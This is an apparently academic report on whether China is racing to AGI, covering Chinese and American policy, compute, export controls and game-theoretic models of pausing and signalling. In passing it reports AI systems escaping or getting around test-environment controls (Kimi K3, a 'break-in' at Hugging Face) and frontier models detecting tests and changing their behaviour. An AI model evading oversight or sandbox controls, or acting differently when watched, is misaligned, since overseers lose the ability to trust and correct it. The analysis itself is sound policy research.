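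Chinese researchers who write 通用人工智能 probably mean AGI, but the Politburo probably meant something closer to ChatGPT when it stressed the development of 通用人工智能 in spring 2023. That was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the Politburo's meaning by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and described the general kind as still in its early stages. Party media often clarify new policies in this way. The example comes from ChinaTalk, which in early 2025 staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing.

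Even a Chinese writer who does mean AGI may be thinking of something less dangerous than an American would. In January 2026, *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a prominent AI safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It begins by observing that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng defines AGI as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Superintelligence, he says, would be "a life-like entity" with its own consciousness, and harder to control. An official who accepts these definitions can promote AGI wholeheartedly and still regard superintelligence as a separate and much more dangerous project.

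### Plans

A government racing to AGI would probably set a dated capability target and put somebody in charge of meeting it. China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a different emphasis. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), quotes its instruction to 深化拓展“人工智能+” ("deepen and expand 'AI Plus'") and to use China's data, complete range of industries and many settings for applying the technology. Yang describes AI as a tool of production rather than a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could cause 战略误判 ("strategic misjudgement"). He was one of three scholars invited to comment by a Party theory magazine, so his article isn't official doctrine, but it seems very unlikely that the magazine would have chosen it if China were racing to AGI.

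Ministries also measure success by adoption. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, a Bulgarian news report, gives figures that the industry ministry presented in early December 2026. More than 30% of China's large industrial firms now use AI in production, and companies have developed over 400 humanoid robot models and shipped over 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in half a year. The ministry's research priorities include high-performance chips, basic algorithms, brain-inspired AI and "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave. A government would fund all four whether it wanted AGI or better robots.

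Xi has made AI a higher political priority. He opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai himself in July 2026, and *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) describes his presence as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In *People's Daily* in February 2025, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, had already called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and said the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. ChinaTalk's Believer treats this as race rhetoric. Gao's remarks do show that people near the leadership think AI matters enormously, but a country can believe this about AI as a whole without expecting a sudden, decisive moment when one state reaches AGI.

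### Money and compute

If leaders thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything, they would concentrate money and chips on the few teams with a chance of getting there. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced the largest public commitment cited in ChinaTalk's debate, 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend. The Chinese money also has to fund chips, robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft, and state banks dislike speculative bets.

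Private spending showed a similar gap. Alibaba promised to spend $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. These figures are nearly two years old and both countries have spent heavily since, but China's share of the world's compute has remained small.

China's small amount of compute is weak evidence about what its government wants, because American export controls limit what it can have. Yang admits that foreigners still control China's supply of high-end training chips. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the country added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for several clusters of 100,000, the scale that American companies were building. But Chinese owners spread them over many small clusters and left many of those underused. When the industry ministry listed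 AGI in a funding round, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips and put AGI in the same category as the metaverse.

The state's ambitions have grown since then. In November 2026 three government bodies published a computing plan for 2030, and *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus (2026)* describes a target of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. That is about ten times the earlier figure, but only a tenth the size of the clusters American companies were building in early 2025. The target is a minimum, so some clusters may be far larger. The plan also covers 6G, satellite internet and submarine cables, and the economist Liu Gang described it as infrastructure for an "intelligent economy". It partly confirms the Jamestown Foundation's prediction that the state would set more specific targets for compute. The Foundation also expected targets for model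 capability, which would be much stronger evidence of a race.

### Secrecy and central organisation

China has run a crash programme before, the "Two bombs, one satellite" state project that gave it nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. A similar effort for AGI would gather the best researchers and most of the chips under one authority and keep the results secret.

The nearest thing in public view to a Chinese state push for AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and national ministries helped to set up in 2020. According to CSET, it openly aims at AGI, has recruited some 30 top scientists trained at American and British universities, and is run by Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite". But scientists who want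 funding often say such things, and there is no sign that the leadership agreed. The institute also chose not to build the very large language models that most people now expect to lead to AGI. Instead, it uses ideas from neuroscience to study how AI can learn many tasks from little data. That would be an odd approach for the Chinese state to back if it were betting everything on reaching AGI soon.

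Private companies build China's strongest language models and give them away. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, notes with pride that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, present the release of Kimi K3 as a Chinese contribution to the world. Beijing appears not to expect a decisive advantage from these models, since it lets anyone download them, including the Pentagon.

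Openness suits a country that is behind. It attracts users and, as Zhou remarks, undermines the profits of American companies that charge for closed models. If China took the lead, its government might lose its enthusiasm for openness. Outsiders can't rule out a secret programme alongside the public one from published evidence, but it would have to take chips and talent from companies that are short of both. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

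### What companies say

Chinese founders talk about AGI much as American ones do. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng saying "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), said that AGI已是确定性事件 ("AGI is a certainty") and set out a path to artificial superintelligence, which he called the ultimate goal. But Baidu's Robin Li said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

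More recently, some companies have begun to talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

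The Jamestown Foundation goes too far in using Wu's words as evidence that the "Party-state" considers AGI attainable and necessary. In early 2025, Wu himself made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that because wages make up half of world GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba also has reason to know that its interests can differ from the Party's, since regulators cracked down on it a few years after its founder, Jack Ma, attended the premier's symposia. Liang met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, after DeepSeek's success, but the government work report that followed contained little for him beyond AI Plus and AI-enabled phones. ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case about the government, and that asking "Is China racing?" wrongly treats founders, investors and officials as wanting the same thing.

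### Chinese fears of losing control

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control before China's leaders did. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces the idea to a safety framework that experts drew up under the internet regulator in September 2024. The experts could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later, the regulator's expanded version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers must be able to block improper behaviour and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

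At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that China must 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), as Zhang (2026) quotes him in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable AI system"). He repeated the point at the White House in September. Qing Yuan (2026) went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The article said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely,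 as a "burst" of intelligence, and others may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

None of these texts calls for slowing down. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a horse that can run a thousand li in a day and should run 既跑得快又跑得稳 ("both fast and steadily"). An official commentary, Qiushi Online's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is reckless. Chinese policy also uses words for control in several ways. 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable") describes chips and software that foreigners can't withhold, while 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") describes AI that does what it should. These subjects are easily mixed. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that, under the heading of keeping AI safe and controllable, Xi both called for human control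 and told countries not to overstretch national security, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports that he also saw AI as an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, listed deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms among AI's dangers in a front-page article for the Central Party School's newspaper. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu proposed using more AI, through a national network to detect threats, and depending less on foreign technology.

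The two kinds of fear have opposite effects in the last section's models. Fear of a system that nobody controls raises D, the harm from a shared catastrophe, and makes a joint pause more attractive. Fear of American models breaking into Chinese networks makes a pause harder to accept, because it raises L, the harm from losing to the rival. A Chinese official who says AI is dangerous may be expressing either fear.

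#### Reactions to the accidents of 2026

Chinese commentators took the July break-in at Hugging Face seriously. Eight days after the company disclosed it, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that what humanity had long feared had finally happened. The article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may get out of control?"), explained why an AI with no malice could still do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, and cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. But Zhong blamed the American approach, which in his view follows the market and neglects safety. On this view, China has a reason to criticise the United States but little reason to slow its own companies.

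In September, Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and the *Global Times* reported the warning to Chinese readers (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). A week later, Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report, and should therefore build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). This is a coherent position for labs that are behind, although Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had already got around the controls of a British government test environment in August.

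Advisers to the Chinese state were just as unwilling to slow down in December. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen said "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and markets should determine the pace of development. He distrusted calls for a slowdown from executives with a stake in the outcome, but he wanted mandatory reporting of incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more worried and cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set.

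These scientists matter because Chinese policy does not all come from Xi. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the scholars and researchers who help shape that policy. Zeng Yi, one of the more alarmed scientists, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Without good surveys of Chinese officials, we have only anecdotal evidence of how common each view is. One participant in unofficial US–China talks commented under ChinaTalk's debate that he had met more AGI sceptics than believers.

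Within the Chinese system, the military's views on AGI are the hardest to determine. A Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments in September to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race, and Qing Yuan warned that algorithmic misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. But these statements come from a diplomat and a journal writer, not military planners, and they concern today's weapons, so they don't show whether the People's Liberation Army expects AGI or thinks it would be decisive.

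### Washington as Beijing might see it

A Chinese analyst who applied the same tests to the United States would start with the November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation has no Chinese equivalent, but the commission can only advise Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", but much of it concerns faster permits for data centres, AI adoption, open models and exports to allies, and without the title those parts could be taken for an American version of AI Plus.

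Trump's own statements are hard to interpret. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, he wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). He added that China's position was the same and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders then agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term as ambiguous as 通用人工智能. A Chinese official who had read Zeng's definition could think Trump was refusing any limit on conscious machines, when he may just have been talking about AI.

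Two months later Trump seemed to change his mind. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had favoured modest voluntary safeguards all along, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Others in the administration disagree about whether to regulate AI at all. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It also quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it.

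American investment and compute look far more like a race than the American government's actions do. Zhou cites the $500 billion planned for Stargate and reports that Bessent is encouraging leading AI companies to put about 5% of their shares into a vehicle that the government would choose. He argues this shows that Washington is abandoning its hands-off tradition and treating AI as an instrument of national security. But he also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and concludes that American officials are deeply divided over who should control AI. A government in an all-out race would be unlikely to blacklist one of its best AI laboratories.

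#### What export controls reveal

Export controls are the American policy that Chinese writers mention most. Cai Cuihong, an American studies professor at Fudan University, told the Chinese site Guancha that three administrations had shared the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where she is deputy director, the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, Biden's guarded a short list of technologies under its "small yard, high fence" policy, and the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of using repeated export controls to split the industry and of destroying the trust that cooperation needs.

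The controls do not prove that Washington is racing to AGI, though they would help a state that was. The campaign against Huawei began years before ChatGPT, when few officials had heard of AGI, so a wish to contain China is enough to explain its start. Officials can also support controls for the sake of safety. Several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred that the real answer was "the larger, the better".

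Economic fears can also motivate controls. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarised the worry in Washington that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, because Chinese firms would flood the world with cheap cars, drones and solar panels. This worry implies a high value of L without any reference to AGI.

Chip sales are the best evidence against an all-out race. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A president who thought that AGI was close and that the winner would take all should not sell his rival the scarcest input. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that critics of the sales are right if superintelligence is near, but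 that if it is far off, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings thought it was far off because AI progress had plateaued, a claim that the models of 2026 have made hard to defend. The conditional argument still holds, and it suggests that the people who approved the sales either didn't expect AGI soon or didn't think about it at all.

Chinese observers disagree about how to interpret this. Cai sees steady containment. The political economist Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, which would make the pursuit of superintelligence an expensive mistake that China need not copy. Washington's most consistent belief appears to be that China is the rival to beat. Administrations that disagreed on almost everything else have shared it, but their officials have differed on how near, how decisive and how dangerous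 AGI is, and Trump's own views have changed within months.

### What would tell the two readings of China apart

Much of the evidence people cite fits both readings, because a government would subsidise chips, refuse to slow its companies and talk about winning an advantage whether it wanted AGI or a modern economy. The table lists observations that would favour one reading.

| What to watch | If adoption comes first | If AGI is the goal | Position in December 2026 |
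|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | Many, serving different regions and industries | A few very large ones, reserved for the best labs | Target of more than 10,000 accelerators per cluster |
| Foreign chips | Officials limit imports to protect Chinese chipmakers | Officials let labs buy every chip they can | Depends on American licences as well as Chinese policy |
| Best models | Companies keep publishing the weights | The state stops publication | Leading models have open weights |
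| Official targets | Share of firms that use AI | A level of capability, with a date | Ministries report adoption |
| Organisation | Ministries and companies share the work | One central body directs labs, staff and compute | No such body is publicly known |
| Wording | General-purpose AI as a tool | 通用人工智能 defined as human-level, or a plan for superintelligence | Superintelligence appears mainly as a danger |

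No single sign would be enough to show what a government believes about AGI, because companies might close their models just to earn more, and a very large computing cluster could serve millions of chatbot users. ChinaTalk suggests looking for a sharp concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements at the same time.

How Chinese officials allocate scarce chips may be the most informative test, because they have to choose between factories and frontier research, whereas a policy document can praise both. If more H200s arrive and officials send them to the two or three labs closest to the frontier, at the expense of the factories and hospitals that AI Plus is meant to serve, the Jamestown Foundation's reading will look much stronger.

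## How one state's statements, lead and threats change the other's choice

Beijing judges American intentions partly by what Americans say and do, and Washington judges China the same way, so each government's beliefs, which we have so far treated as fixed, can change. Either government can push the other towards a race or away from one, sometimes without meaning to.

### Talk of a race

In the game with accident risk, a state should pause only if it puts the chance of its rival racing below one half. Suppose American politicians announce that China is racing and vow to beat it. Chinese leaders then raise their estimate of the chance that America is racing from 40% to 60%, so they start racing. American analysts notice the new Chinese data centres and conclude that China was racing all along. In fact China started only after the American speeches, but the analysts will probably never discover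 this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that races may persuade its rival that the rival can avoid domination only by racing too, and may also persuade it, wrongly, that a joint pause was never possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing relies heavily on one state's choice influencing the other's. In one of their payoff tables, a joint pause and racing alone are each worth 3, a joint race is worth 1 and pausing alone is worth 0. If a state's choice had no effect on its rival, these payoffs would never favour a pause, because racing does equally well against a rival that pauses and better against one that races. If racing makes the rival certain to race, pausing is the better choice when it brings the rival's chance of racing below two-thirds. If racing makes the rival only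 60% likely to race, pausing has to cut that chance to below 40%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, so these percentages are only illustrative, and nobody knows how strongly either government would respond.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the origins of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues report his conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for the story in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. *When the Chips Are Down*, which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in April 2026, treats technology companies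 and their allies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues draw on both works to argue that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry. They think some of the lobbyists believe what they say, while others may be inflating the threat.

OpenAI has opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America in the race against China. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". All three would gain from lighter regulation of American AI, which is a good reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

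American planners have reasons to worry apart from anything lobbyists tell them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, observe that markedly more projects now openly aim at superintelligence, and they name Alibaba alongside Meta. Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that a leading country could eventually use AI to make its advantage permanent. These points justify alarm about the technology and about what Chinese companies might build, but they do not show that the Chinese state is racing, which is the claim mainly responsible for making a pause look pointless to Americans.

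There is little sign so far that American talk of an AI race has provoked a Chinese crash programme, even two years after a congressional commission called for an American one. But the talk can do harm without starting a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that it creates mistrust, which makes the two countries less able to cooperate on anything to do with AI.

### Warnings

A government that wants its rival to slow down may warn it that AGI could be catastrophic. But anything that could wipe out humanity must be extremely powerful, and the rival may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

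Amadori and colleagues describe two schools of thought that show how easily this could happen. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and disagree mainly about whether its makers can control it. An official who accepts everything in a warning except the part about control will therefore come to believe the dominance doctrine.

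Adding the cost of a crash programme to the simplest model of the race shows when a warning backfires. Suppose a sceptical state thinks that superintelligence would be worth 1 unit, that a catastrophe would lose it 1 unit, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5%. It expects to gain 0.9 by building alone, so it doesn't start a programme that costs 2. Then its rival convinces it that superintelligence would be worth 20 and that a catastrophe would lose it 40. If it now puts the risk at 10%, it expects to gain 14 before paying for the programme, so it starts one. If it puts the risk at 40%, it expects to lose 4 and stays out. With these numbers, the warning prevents a race only if it convinces the state that the risk is above 30%.

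If a state already believes in the power of superintelligence and is racing because it puts the risk at 10%, a warning that convinces it the risk is 40% can only help. So warnings are safest with governments that already expect a great deal from AGI, and most likely to backfire with sceptical ones. The Chinese government seems closer to the sceptics. Eric Xu of Huawei concluded from the American warnings of September 2026 that Chinese labs should build faster, although Huawei also sells the chips they would need.

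Even a government that accepts the danger of superintelligence may build it if it is more afraid of losing to a rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, it will build. A warning would have to raise its estimate of the risk above 20% to change that choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

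What a warning emphasises also matters. If American engineers describe exactly how an agent escaped from a test environment, their Chinese counterparts mostly learn that such systems are hard to control. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, by contrast, Dario Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so this hope is unlikely to reassure a Chinese Communist official. Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

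A successful warning about superintelligence could even make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Policymakers who do so neglect the danger of losing control, but they also have little reason to attack a rival's project. If they come to take superintelligence seriously, they may worry more about losing control and also see more reason to attack.

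### Assurances and costly signals

A state that wants a joint pause has to convince its rival that it will honor the pause. Saying so is not enough, because a state that planned to race would say the same thing in the hope of slowing its rival down.

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think is closely tied to a state's real abilities or intentions, so it is harder to fake. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make signals more convincing. A state can "sink costs" by giving up something now that it will not get back, as a government does when it dismantles a data centre. It can also "tie its hands" so that it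 will be worse off later if it breaks its word, as a government does when it promises its voters a pause and would lose their support by cheating.

Andrew Kydd applied this idea to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A gesture reassures a rival if a trustworthy state would make it and a state that wanted to exploit the rival would not. In this report's first table, a state that fears accidents gets −3 from a joint race and 0 from a joint pause, so it gains 3 by persuading its rival to pause. A state that ignores accidents gets −1 from a joint race and +1 from racing alone, so it gains only 2 by tricking its rival into pausing. A gesture that lowers a state's payoff by 2.5 would therefore be worthwhile only for the state that fears accidents.

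Even that state would have to be at least 83% sure that its rival would pause in response for the gesture to be worthwhile. A smaller sacrifice can work if it would hurt an exploiter more, as giving up a purely offensive weapon would. Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states can reassure each other more easily when they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Telling them apart is difficult with AI because the same model can find software flaws for either repair or attack.

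An imperfect signal can still change a rival's choice. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state is cautious. If 80% of cautious states and 20% of reckless ones would make a certain gesture, seeing it should raise the rival's estimate to 73%. In the game with accident risk, that is enough to move the rival from racing to pausing.

Karl Mueller, writing for Kreps and colleagues, expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict. But he warns that reputations change slowly, because foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions. A state that races hard may therefore lose trust that it cannot quickly regain through restraint.

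#### Safety tests, training pauses and chips

Companies can show that they take accidents seriously by publishing their failures. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, and the testing organisation METR published its own investigation. Such reports embarrass a company and may attract regulators' attention. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, and a company can publish a report without slowing its work. Good test results are even less convincing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. A rival may learn a lot about the dangers of AI from published tests, but little about whether the company or its government would accept a pause.

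A company that pauses training loses time and perhaps customers, but a rival government can't easily check that the computers have stopped or that the researchers haven't moved to another project. A pause by one company also doesn't commit its competitors or its government, and a company that stops after an accident may just be making repairs. An American company that is six to nine months ahead would lose so little from a few weeks' pause that it could pause just to appear cooperative. The same pause by a Chinese company would be more convincing, because a company that is behind gives up more of its chance of winning by pausing.

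Chip sales are the hardest of these signals to reverse, because a government can't take back chips it has delivered. Rendall and colleagues count them as evidence that Washington has not consistently been racing. However, a Chinese official could conclude that Washington allowed the sales for the sake of Nvidia's profits or to keep China dependent on American chips. Selling chips is also an odd way to encourage restraint, because it helps the rival go faster. If China turned out to be racing, America would have given up part of its lead without getting any restraint in return.

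Export controls are also a costly signal, but of hostility. They cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, which helps convince Beijing that Washington is serious about holding China back. An American president who wants to reassure China while keeping the controls has to persuade it that they serve some purpose other than dominance.

Mueller mentions some more unusual options, such as leaving American data centres open to attack or bringing allies into a joint project so that they can restrain Washington. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They put more hope in verification, which makes cheating visible even though it doesn't make it less tempting.

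### Negotiating from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to build a lead that it could use for safety work. He also expected it to offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win. Under the terms that Amadori and colleagues quote, America would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expected China to agree because it would know that it could not win.

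The models of the race support part of this argument, since a leader needs less fear of catastrophe than a follower to accept a pause. A lead could therefore give America time for a pause that it would be willing to take. But the deal also has to satisfy China, and Aschenbrenner's timing makes that difficult. China has reason to keep racing while it can still catch up, and once it can't, nothing forces America to keep its promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rival.

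Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without China attacking first. America would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, but they see little such interest in the Trump administration. Trump's talk of joint guardrails in November 2026 slightly weakens this objection, though he could easily change his mind again. Superintelligence might also let a small group seize power in the United States, in which case China could not be sure who would be keeping America's promises.

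Katzke and Futerman argue that America could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and America would have no reason to race them. The second is that America keeps its progress secret, but a project of that size would probably show up in electricity use, construction and the movement of researchers. The third is that China thinks it is likely to win, but that requires a race so close that America has no months to spare for safety.

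If China can steal American models, it keeps up and the lead disappears, but protecting the project from spies gives China a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That result shows how the players thought such a crisis would go, which is weak evidence of what governments would do.

#### Whether a lead would last

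Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. If a state with AI at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 29, a lead of a few months might be enough. But the state might be able to dominate only a rival still at level 15, and they give several reasons why such a large gap would be hard to achieve.

The leader has to discover each advance, while the follower can learn from the leader's models or steal them. AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop the best-equipped state hackers. Better AI also does not instantly produce a better military, because factories still have to build drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

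Advocates of a lead can reply that automated research could make a small lead grow instead of shrink, if each AI system quickly found better ways to train the next. Aschenbrenner thought that AI could then go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in a few months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody could control the result, in which case no state would gain the advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that moving fast enough to gain a decisive lead would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. This is a good reply to people who take loss of control seriously, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, and those people are the most likely to want a race.

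#### Whether a lead would overcome nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China having no good way to refuse. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons would still give China one. To remove that deterrent, America would have to destroy China's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop practically all of them from reaching American cities.

A state launching a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Even a superintelligent adviser would therefore struggle to give a president reliable odds of success. China could make the task harder by adding decoys, hiding more weapons or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

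Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. An attacker can use many decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean, apparently in part because it was concerned about American missile defence.

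Even a modest arsenal can protect a state from invasion. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make invading it far too dangerous. By the same reasoning, the United States could not conquer China, or force it to give way on an issue it considered vital, even if AGI transformed the American economy. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a state take territory that matters less to its opponent, and he discusses how better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan.

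Fearon's argument is strongest if AI advances gradually, because countermeasures take time to build. A very sudden leap might leave a rival no time to build them, although the leading state would also need time to turn new ideas into weapons. Fearon excludes some extreme possibilities, such as AI that can control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They add that humans guessing what superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

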